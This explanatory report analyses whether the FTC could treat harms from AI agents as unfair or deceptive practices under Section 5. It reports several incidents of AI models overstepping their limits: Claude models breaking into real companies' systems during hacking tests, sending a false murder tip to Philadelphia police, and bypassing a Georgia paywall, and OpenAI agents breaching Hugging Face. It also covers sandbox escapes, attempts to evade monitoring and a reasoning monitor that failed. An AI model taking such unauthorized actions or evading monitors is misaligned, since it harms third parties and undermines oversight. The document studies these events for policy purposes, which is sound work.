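When Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police of Claude's false tip on October 7, they searched the website's records and found it marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department nevertheless reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

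Bot Mutiny gave the delay as two months, but Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip. The police objection is compatible with Anthropic's assessment that the impact was minimal. The tip did little harm because it ended up in the police website's spam records, not because Anthropic caught it. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

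### Public bodies

Some of the incidents in Anthropic's October report involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The company said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic did not name the site.

On October 25, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) identified another affected public body, reporting that Claude had obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia provides for a fee. Anthropic staff were using the model for a statistics project, and a spokesperson said it had bypassed the paywall "without being asked to". Rijo's October 9 report had already described Claude querying a state agency's database without paying its fee. This was probably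 the same incident, though neither account confirms it.

The "voter data" Claude took consisted of aggregate vote counts, and the spokesperson said that Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed or pulled any voting records. Georgia officials agreed that Claude had bypassed the paywall, but Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reported that they saw no foul play. The only loss to the state that anyone has described is the unpaid fee. The incident still drew attention because it became public shortly before the midterm elections and because Claude had been doing routine data work, which many of Anthropic's customers also use it for.

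In September, as Mills recounted, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some run by the US government. A failed attempt may cause no damage, but the agency that runs the site still has to investigate.

### Incidents with no identified victim

For some incidents, nobody has publicly identified a victim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described this incident as separate from the break-ins Anthropic reported. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment and said it would assess it later.

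Mills's unnamed sources gave a much larger figure, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from sandboxes, website hijackings and attempts to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts and incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

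A low rate of misbehavior can produce a large total when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. In one set of experiments, Anthropic designed a task that Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete without escaping its sandbox. The model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, according to its system card, the document describing its testing. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would include 1,500 attempts.

Severe incidents appear to be much rarer. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is fairly good evidence, although Anthropic used its own model for the review and its previous search had missed a case.

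There is less evidence about the milder incidents. Rijo noted that Anthropic's October report did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviors appeared. The documents the FTC has demanded could contain those figures.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The dates for the best-documented incidents show where the delays occurred.

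| Incident | When the model acted | When the developer found out | When those affected found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Three other Claude break-ins | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Hugging Face | July | By July 21 | Before OpenAI's disclosure | Mid-July |
| Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |

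Anthropic was slow to notice the break-ins but fairly quick to report them. It identified the first three on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, about three months after the earliest one. The Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the test machines' internet connections beforehand, watched the tests in real time and read the records more thoroughly. Those are ordinary precautions, and failing to take them seems harder to excuse than failing to predict how a new model would behave.

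The Philadelphia dates are less informative because Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July and could have found the tip at any time between then and early October. If it found the tip in early October, the main failure was in monitoring, but if it found the tip in August, it delayed acting on it. FTC staff could resolve this by asking when an employee first read the transcript.

### What the companies changed

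Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. On August 31 it announced broader changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had built a system that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams. According to Axios, those teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they can test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

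Anthropic's tests of these measures had mixed results. Anthropic reported that the new blocking system reliably caught the behaviors seen in the break-ins. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate leaves Anthropic heavily dependent on its other protections.

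In October, the company went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught the milder behaviors too. These may be harder to catch, since submitting a false tip looks much like submitting any other form. Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely and had added measures to block actions like the one in Georgia.

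Anthropic also signed an initial eight-week agreement with the nonprofit METR for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information with it. This access could explain the FTC's interest in METR, which may have evidence about the incidents that doesn't come from Anthropic's public account.

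OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out the company's plans, which include tighter network controls for research, regular security testing, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe. In late September, shortly before it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman admitted that the company's review of past incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

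Both companies therefore argue that their released products had protections the tested models lacked. If so, customers faced less danger than the break-ins suggest. The argument is weaker for the police tip and the Georgia data, which did not come from hacking exercises. The legal test for an unfair practice determines how much of this counts as harm to consumers.

### The instruction to report incidents at once

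On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report on unintended actions, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. Stanciuc described the instruction as covering "rogue behaviour", but did not define the term or give a penalty for ignoring the instruction. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, but if the term also covers every failed attempt to leave a sandbox, a company could have to file thousands of reports.

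An instruction to report incidents immediately also does little about those that nobody has noticed. It would have brought Anthropic's July notices forward by three days, but the incidents had already gone unnoticed for up to three months. To notice incidents sooner, companies would have to monitor their models more closely while the models are working.

The public may not learn of an incident even when a company promptly tells the government. Anthropic told the White House and Georgia's secretary of state about the vote counts weeks before the story broke. According to Curi and Isenstadt, who cited an unnamed source, administration officials urged the secretary of state's office to disclose the incident sooner, but it did not.

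## When harm from an AI system counts as an unfair practice

Section 5 bans unfair practices without defining them. Congress supplied a test in 1994, mainly to limit the FTC. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the agency can declare an act or practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

- It "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury themselves.
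- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC does not have to show that the company lied or meant any harm, so an accident can qualify.

The wording comes from a letter that the FTC's commissioners sent to two senators in December 1980. According to Judge Tjoflat's 2018 decision in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, the agency had tried in 1978 to ban all advertising directed at children, partly on the ground that it was immoral. Congress retaliated by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In the letter, the commissioners gave up the idea of punishing conduct merely for being unethical. Anthropic's admission that its models were reckless in pursuing their tasks would therefore not be enough for an unfairness case, because the FTC would also need to show an actual or likely injury.

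### What counts as injury

In the 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money, but that unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. Trivial or speculative harm does not qualify, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either, though the commissioners allowed for exceptions in extreme cases where they could clearly show a tangible injury.

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if enough people suffer them. If an AI agent wrongly charged two million subscribers $3 each, the total loss would be $6 million.

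A severe injury to a few people can also be enough. The FTC applied all three parts of the test in its case against the tractor maker International Harvester (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984). When drivers loosened the fuel cap on a hot tractor, gasoline could shoot out and catch fire. The company had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors over four decades, and the FTC knew of 12 such accidents with injuries, which killed one person and burned 11. The commissioners held that the company's failure to warn its customers was unfair.

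Harvester argued that the drivers could have avoided the accidents by following the manuals' advice to leave the cap alone. The commissioners disagreed, because drivers who had never heard of a fuel geyser did not know how important that advice was. The company eventually spent about $2.8 million on an effective warning campaign, which the commissioners considered a modest cost compared with the deaths and burns the campaign could have prevented. They added that they would not impose costs of millions of dollars to prevent "a bruised elbow".

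Unwanted intrusion is harder to classify. In 2007 a federal judge in Wyoming found substantial injury in a case against Accusearch, a company that sold people's private phone records online. Some of the victims had been stalked or harassed, and many had paid to change phone companies. OpenAI's leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users would make a stronger case if it had similarly concrete consequences than if strangers only had the chance to see the images.

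### Wyndham and poor data security

The 1980 letter was aimed mostly at sales tactics. One of its examples was a company whose repairmen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy something. The FTC later applied the same test to companies that failed to protect customers' data, and the hotel company Wyndham challenged its power to do so.

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015), the breaches allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, or about $17 per card. Gibson Dunn's *Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's Authority to Regulate Cybersecurity* (2015) recounted that the FTC blamed Wyndham's failure to use encryption, firewalls and strong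 passwords.

In August 2015 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that the FTC could treat poor cybersecurity as unfair without first writing rules on it, and that Wyndham had received fair notice. Wyndham had pointed out that criminals, not the hotels, stole the data. The court replied that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly.

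Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets for being careless about banana peels. Duff on Hospitality Law quotes the court calling this "alarmist to say the least" and adding that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

The ruling is a limited precedent because the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the FTC's allegations as true. JD Supra noted that the agency would still have had to prove substantial injury at trial, and that inconvenience to customers would not have been enough. Wyndham settled that December, before trial.

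### LabMD and the limits of the test

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Someone had installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, and for about ten months other users of the network could download a document with the personal details of 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the document and then tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

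There was no evidence that any patient had suffered identity theft, and an administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision, holding that the disclosure was itself an injury to the patients' privacy and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause further injury. They took "likely" to mean a significant risk, which could include a low probability of a large injury.

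LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta. In a preliminary ruling, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the judges suspended the FTC's order and doubted both grounds for it. They questioned whether purely intangible harm counts and did not think "likely" could describe something with a low likelihood.

The court never settled either question. In its 2018 decision it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was unfair, and threw out the order because it was too vague to enforce. *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, included the kind of injury a data breach must cause in its list of questions left open.

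Tjoflat's opinion did add a requirement that the FTC base its idea of unfairness on "clear and well-established" policy in the Constitution, statutes or court-made law. This goes further than the 1980 letter, in which the commissioners said consumer injury could be enough by itself. The FTC could probably meet the requirement in a case about AI break-ins, because negligence law and the statutes against breaking into computers are both well established.

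The court also suggested that the FTC would have done better with a narrower case about the one unauthorized program. In a case against an AI developer, the equivalent would be to allege that the company failed to check whether its test machines were offline, rather than that its whole safety program was unreasonable.

The two appeals courts' rulings don't bind judges in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. But if the FTC issued an order against Anthropic through its own administrative process, the company could appeal in any circuit where it does business. Those circuits probably include the Eleventh, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to choose it.

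### Two unfairness cases about AI

In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. The software was supposed to identify suspected shoplifters, but it produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, accused them in public and sometimes called the police. Rite Aid settled and agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's theory, but the agency has treated an AI system's errors as a source of consumer injury.

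The other case is less encouraging for the agency. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr, an AI writing assistant, was unfair because it could generate unlimited customer reviews with invented details. Ferguson, then one of five commissioners, dissented, arguing that a tool with legitimate uses does not become illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC canceled the Rytr order and concluded that the complaint had not met the law's requirements.

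### A model under test enters a stranger's system

A Claude model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as a fictional target. In that case, the easiest part of the unfairness test to meet is that the victims could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Neither the company nor the users whose data the model downloaded knew that the exercise was taking place. Anthropic could argue that the company should have had better security, but that argument would not work against the users.

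The FTC would also have a good answer on benefits. Hacking tests are valuable, but the open internet connection added nothing to this one, and checking the connection beforehand would have taken little effort.

Substantial injury is the hardest part to prove. If nobody outside Anthropic and its testing partner ever saw the data, the case closely resembles LabMD's. The deletion of records is more promising for the FTC because restoring them may have taken the company time and money. Hugging Face may have spent much more investigating the break-in to its own systems and repairing the damage.

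### A false report to a public body

The third part of the test is the easiest to meet because the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police benefited no one. Anthropic could point to the value of the exercise that produced the tip, but it could have run the exercise on copies of webpages.

Substantial injury is again the hardest part to show. The tip went into a spam folder. Even if a victim's family had heard about it and been distressed, emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count. A detective's wasted time is a real loss, but it falls on the police department, and the statute protects "consumers". The FTC would have to argue that a public agency is a consumer or that the public suffers when police waste time.

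The result could be different if the tip had named someone. An innocent person who lost a job or paid a lawyer because of a false accusation would have suffered a concrete injury, much as Rite Aid's customers did when employees searched them or called the police. A large number of vague tips could also cause harm if they delayed responses to genuine ones, but nobody has reported this.

### A paying user's agent exceeds its instructions

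Suppose a subscriber asks an AI agent to compare flights and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket. Injury is the easiest part to show, because the subscriber is plainly a consumer and has lost money. In 2016 a federal court in Seattle held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for purchases their children made in apps without the parents' consent. The court also counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as an injury.

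Avoidability is the hardest part. The developer would say that the subscriber could have withheld the credit card, required the agent to ask before each purchase, or read the warning that it makes mistakes. But if the agent ignored a setting that required confirmation, the subscriber had already taken the reasonable precaution. If the subscriber had turned that setting off after a clear warning about unwanted purchases, the FTC's case would be much weaker.

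A general warning probably wouldn't be enough. Harvester's customers had instructions about the fuel cap but did not know that gasoline could spray on them. Likewise, a subscriber would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" that an agent may delete files or spend money without permission.

The harms and benefits could also be closely balanced. An agent that asks permission at every step is safer but less useful, and some customers would accept a few errors in exchange for speed. The FTC would do better to object to a missing safeguard for purchases and deletions than to autonomous agents in general.

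### A criminal misuses a released model

If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software and empties a stranger's bank account, the easiest part of the unfairness test to meet is that the victim could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The victim had no say in the model's release and may never have heard of its developer. The financial injury is also clear.

The hardest part for the FTC is showing that the benefits don't outweigh the harm, because the same model may help millions of people with lawful work. The FTC could strengthen its case by challenging a narrower decision than the release itself, such as leaving known criminals' accounts open, which benefits few honest customers.

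Causation is another obstacle, since the criminal decided to steal. But *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) would help the agency, especially in California, where the ruling binds federal trial judges. Neovi ran a website where people could create checks, but it did not properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' money. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, held Neovi liable for an unfair practice because it had reason to know about the fraud and had not done enough to stop it.

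A general-purpose model is further removed from the crime than a website that issues checks. Ferguson's position on Rytr also makes a broad misuse case unlikely while he chairs the agency. Yet Curi reported that Ferguson had echoed the view that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. The two views are consistent if he objects to a developer's careless safeguards but not to the mere possibility of misuse.

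### The objection that a testing error is not a practice toward consumers

Anthropic could argue that the first two kinds of case fall outside Section 5, whatever the details of the test. It was not selling anything to the organizations whose systems its models entered, or to the Philadelphia police, and its mistake occurred in internal research. On this view, Section 5 regulates how companies treat the public in the marketplace, and ordinary negligence law covers research accidents.

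The argument that a mistake is not a "practice" is fairly weak. The statute covers an "act or practice", so a single act can be enough. Anthropic's failure to check the connections also affected several tests over months, so the FTC could reasonably call it a practice.

The argument about consumers is better, but the FTC has previously protected people who bought nothing from the company. Its 1980 letter cited a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had distributed free razor blades in a way that could put them in small children's hands. The FTC brought the LabMD case on behalf of patients, although LabMD's customers were their doctors. In the Neovi case, the victims were strangers whose bank accounts the fraudsters had used.

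Businesses can count as consumers too. In 2010 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the FTC against Inc21, a company that had added charges for internet services to the phone bills of small businesses and others who had not agreed to buy them. Many of Harvester's customers were farmers who used their tractors to earn a living. Those precedents would help the FTC argue that a small company counts as a consumer if it had to rebuild its database after a model's attack, though a large technology company would be a less sympathetic consumer.

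None of these cases quite matches that of an AI model breaking into a stranger's system. Philip Morris, Neovi and Inc21 injured people through products or services they had put on the market. Wyndham and LabMD are closer because their failures were internal, but both companies already held the victims' data. The AI developer would have had no previous connection with the victim. The FTC would probably still win this point, since it would be odd if taking a stranger's data were legally safer than failing to protect a customer's. But it would be asking a court to go further than these cases did.

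### Catastrophic risk

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill millions of people, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Suppose that releasing a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10 million deaths. The expected number of deaths would be 10,000, far more than in the Harvester case. But there would be a 99.9% chance that nobody would die, and the statute requires an injury that has happened or is "likely".

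The FTC's reading in LabMD would cover this example, because the commissioners accepted a low probability when the possible injury was large. They had some support in the 1980 letter, which says that an injury can be substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". The Eleventh Circuit's preliminary reading would exclude the example, because the judges understood "likely" to mean something like probable or reasonably expected. On that reading, even a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe would probably not qualify.

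The Eleventh Circuit's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better. In 2016 the judges had to defer to the FTC's interpretation if it was reasonable, but they doubted that it was. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so the agency's position would now be even weaker in court.

The Harvester case is a weak precedent for acting on a small risk of a single catastrophe. Any given tractor had only about a 1 in 108,000 chance of injuring someone, but with 1.3 million tractors in use, some injuries were almost certain, and 12 people had already been hurt. A one-time event with the same probability would most likely never happen.

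The FTC might try to treat exposure to the danger as the injury, since the 1980 letter mentions unwarranted health and safety risks. But in Harvester, the FTC rejected any notion of risk separate from the probability of harm. Otherwise, the commissioners wrote, everyone would be "at risk" at every moment from every possible danger.

The FTC would also have difficulty proving that harm is likely. When it has no record of accidents, it can estimate a risk from the best indirect evidence available. Tests in which models try to escape their sandboxes are evidence that a model might get out, but it would still have to do much more to kill large numbers of people. A company's own estimate would be more damaging. If internal documents showed that executives thought a disaster more likely than not and released the model anyway, the FTC could meet even the strict reading of "likely".

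The FTC could address some of the same dangers more easily by bringing a case about break-ins that have already happened. Poor containment has let models into real systems, and the agency could challenge that without arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Better containment would also reduce the chance of something worse.

The FTC could also decide to leave catastrophic risk to another body. In its 1980 letter, the FTC said it had declined a request for a rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying their safety. It could similarly defer to the Super Intelligence Force, though Ferguson also co-chairs that group.

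## When a claim about an AI product counts as deceptive

The FTC can usually prove deception more easily than unfairness, because it only has to show that a claim would probably mislead sensible customers about something they care about. Nobody needs to have lost money or data, so an AI developer whose models never harmed anyone could still break the law by exaggerating how carefully it tests them.

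### The 1983 test

Section 5 doesn't define "deceptive". The FTC explained how it uses the word in October 1983, in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Under the test that the FTC (1983) set out there, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a statement, an omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
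- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), as the advertisers' trade group ANA (2025) noted in a legal outline.

The FTC doesn't have to produce a customer whom the claim fooled. But it doesn't protect people from every silly misunderstanding. The letter quotes an earlier ruling that a baker isn't liable just because "a few misguided souls" think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A claim can still be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable customers.

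Whether a claim is deceptive also depends on its audience. For example, the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. An engineer may know that a "sandboxed" AI agent sometimes gets out, while an ordinary subscriber may take the word to mean that it can't. The same sentence could therefore be acceptable in technical documentation and deceptive on a chatbot's sign-up page.

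The FTC presumes that a company's direct claims are material, since the company probably made them to influence customers. It also treats claims about safety, cost and performance as material in most cases. An AI developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails doesn't care how the company runs its hacking tests. That might be true of many subscribers, but the FTC accepts customers' preferences as they are, and the letter cites a legal treatise that allows for "sentimental considerations". If enough people chose a chatbot because they thought its developer was unusually careful, a false claim about that care would be material even if the chatbot worked well for them.

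The FTC is more hesitant to act when a product is cheap and people buy it often and can easily judge it. Anyone can judge a chatbot's prose in a few minutes, but customers can't check how well a company isolates its test machines or what it does with their conversations. On those matters, they depend much more on what the company tells them.

### Express and implied claims

An express claim is one the company states directly, such as "our software is 98% accurate". An implied claim is one that customers reasonably infer. For example, Listerine's label put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the label implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds, which it couldn't.

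An AI company might advertise, "Our agent passed 10,000 safety tests. Let it run your inbox." Each sentence could be fine on its own, but together they suggest that the tests were relevant to running an inbox. If the company had tested only whether the agent refused to write malicious software, the advertisement would probably be deceptive.

The FTC can often work out an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. In less obvious cases it needs surveys, expert opinion or customers' testimony. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because the agency's lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

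### Puffery and opinion

Companies can praise their products in terms that nobody takes seriously, such as "the world's most delightful assistant." Lawyers call this puffery. But a claim like "makes 40% fewer factual errors than its closest rival" needs evidence.

Whether vague praise counts as puffery can depend on the text around it. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" told the FTC that the phrase was puffery. The commissioners disagreed because the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, which the phrase made more believable.

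The FTC would probably treat "our safest model yet" as a factual claim, though it sounds like ordinary boasting, because it compares one model with another on a point that matters to customers and that the company could at least partly measure. In a 1972 case about Firestone tires, the FTC wrote that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about safety.

A company can also state an honest opinion if customers understand whose opinion it is and what its limits are. Experts have less room to do this, because the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. AI developers' executives and researchers are often the leading experts on their own models, so an executive who has serious private doubts about a model can't avoid liability by saying "I believe it is safe".

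### Misleading silence

Companies don't have to disclose everything customers might like to know, but silence is deceptive when it fails to correct a false impression that the company's own words, or the sale itself, helped create. For example, a dealer selling a nearly new car for close to its list price may have to disclose that the car has had hard use, because buyers will assume it hasn't.

Selling a product also implies that it is fit for its purpose. If a developer sells an agent for organizing files and knows that it sometimes deletes them, saying nothing would probably be deceptive. Keeping quiet about a break-in during an internal hacking test might be irresponsible, but it would be hard to call deceptive unless the company had said something that the break-in contradicted, such as that its test machines had no internet connection.

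The same rule applies to privacy. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has warned companies selling access to AI models that they can mislead people about data collection "by inclusion or by omission". The agency said it could act against a company that trained its models on customers' data after promising not to.

Small print often fails to correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. An advertisement promising an assistant that never misses a deadline would still be deceptive if the small print said that it sometimes does.

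### Why the FTC doesn't have to prove intent

A company can break the law by accident. If its marketing staff misread an engineer's spreadsheet and published the wrong accuracy figure, the claim would mislead customers as much as a lie would.

Evidence of intent still helps the FTC. If a company meant customers to read an advertisement a certain way, the agency presumes that reading is reasonable. If the company intended an implied claim, the agency also infers that the claim was material. So if a manager's email asked for wording that would make customers think an agent can't spend money without permission, the FTC might not need to run a survey. This is one reason investigators would want marketing files and would question the executives who approved them.

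### What a company needs before it says "tests show"

When a company makes a factual claim, customers assume the company has some reason to believe it. If it has none, the claim is deceptive. This requirement is called substantiation, and the FTC has a separate statement on it, which it reads together with its 1983 letter. The company must have the evidence before it makes the claim, so it normally can't defend an unsupported claim by showing later that the claim was true.

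How much evidence a company needs for a claim depends partly on how it words the claim. If it advertises that "tests show" something, it must have tests that show it. If it mentions no particular kind of proof, the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company needs very little evidence to claim that a chatbot writes funnier birthday cards, but a lot to claim that an agent will never move money without permission, because one error could empty a bank account.

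It is harder to determine what evidence experts consider adequate for AI than for toothpaste, because researchers still disagree about how far a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior in ordinary use. If nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, a company shouldn't claim to have established it, even though it could exploit the uncertainty by saying that its tests were as good as anyone's.

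### How an accurate benchmark score can mislead

AI developers often advertise scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. An accurate score can still mislead customers.

The test behind an advertisement may cover only a small part of what the advertisement suggests. The FTC objected on similar grounds to J.B. Williams's advertising for a tonic that relieved tiredness caused by iron deficiency. Most tired people weren't short of iron, so the tonic did nothing for them. Similarly, a high score on graduate-level physics questions is weak evidence that a model can prepare a tax return.

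The sample may also be unrepresentative. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised the results of surveys of service technicians, but it had surveyed only agencies it had authorized. The FTC held that disclosing this in small print wasn't enough. An AI developer would have a comparable problem if its model's training data included the benchmark questions, or if it published the five scores on which it beat its competitors and left out ten on which it lost.

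Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 60% of the time, and its developer gives it five independent tries at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any try succeeds. The model would score about 99%, but a customer who asks each question once would get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

Home insulation once raised a related problem because companies had no standard way to measure how well it worked. In 1979 the FTC adopted a rule that prescribed a test method and made sellers disclose the result. AI developers mostly choose their own benchmarks and test conditions, so they would be wise to put the important conditions next to the score. Small print can be enough for a minor qualification, but not for whether a model had one try or five.

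### DoNotPay, Workado and Evolv

In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, three were about deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud with AI added to the sales pitch. The other two concerned DoNotPay and Rytr.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The phrase alone might pass for puffery, but the company also told customers that the service could produce valid legal documents. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the results. The company settled for $193,000, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2025.

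Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FTC cited independent testing that put the tool's accuracy at 74.5% on mixed content and 53.2% on non-academic text, which is little better than guessing. The underlying model had been trained only on abstracts from academic papers. Even if the tool was 98% accurate on academic abstracts, the advertisement would have misled anyone who wanted to check a blog post. Workado settled in April 2025, when Ferguson was already chair.

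Evolv made scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. It said they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and set off alarms for things like laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

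Evolv is probably the most useful of the three comparisons for an AI safety case. The buyers were institutions, the claim was about safety, and the people at risk included students who had never seen the advertisements. But Evolv's scanners were the safety product, while a chatbot developer mostly sells something else and talks about safety to win trust. The FTC would therefore find it harder to prove that a developer's safety claims were material to customers' decisions. The eight states suing OpenAI may face this question sooner.

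None of these settlements is a court ruling on what the law requires. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) wrote in March that no court, administrative judge or commission vote appeared to have decided any of the FTC's AI consumer cases on the merits. The cases are good evidence of what the agency will allege but weaker evidence of what it could prove.

### Why the FTC canceled the Rytr order

The FTC also accused Rytr, the AI writing assistant, of deception, alleging that it had given its customers the means to deceive other people with fake reviews. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, rejected both that theory and the unfairness claim.

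The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepted that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception. It listed three situations where this might apply: the company provides the deceptive marketing itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr had reason to know of one.

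The two commissioners added that the FTC would continue to pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay as an example. The reversal therefore protects developers from some claims about what their customers do, but does little to protect them when the FTC challenges their own statements. A developer also remains at risk if it keeps serving a particular customer despite good evidence that the customer is running a scam.

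Ferguson has since taken a tougher tone on AI agents. On September 25, 2026, he objected to language that treats agents like people, because companies could use it to avoid responsibility for what their tools do (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

Zweifel-Keegan also argued that the FTC could enforce the AI companies' White House pledge. It may be able to, because breaking a public promise can be deceptive. But the companies made the pledge to the president, and the FTC would still have to show that customers relied on it or would have cared about it.

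### The proposed policy statement on AI

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline was March 11, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The FTC published a draft on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until July 31. News searches found no final version.

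The draft's premise is that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible within technical limits. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that the FTC quoted the companies' own marketing to support this. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal would therefore deceive its customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

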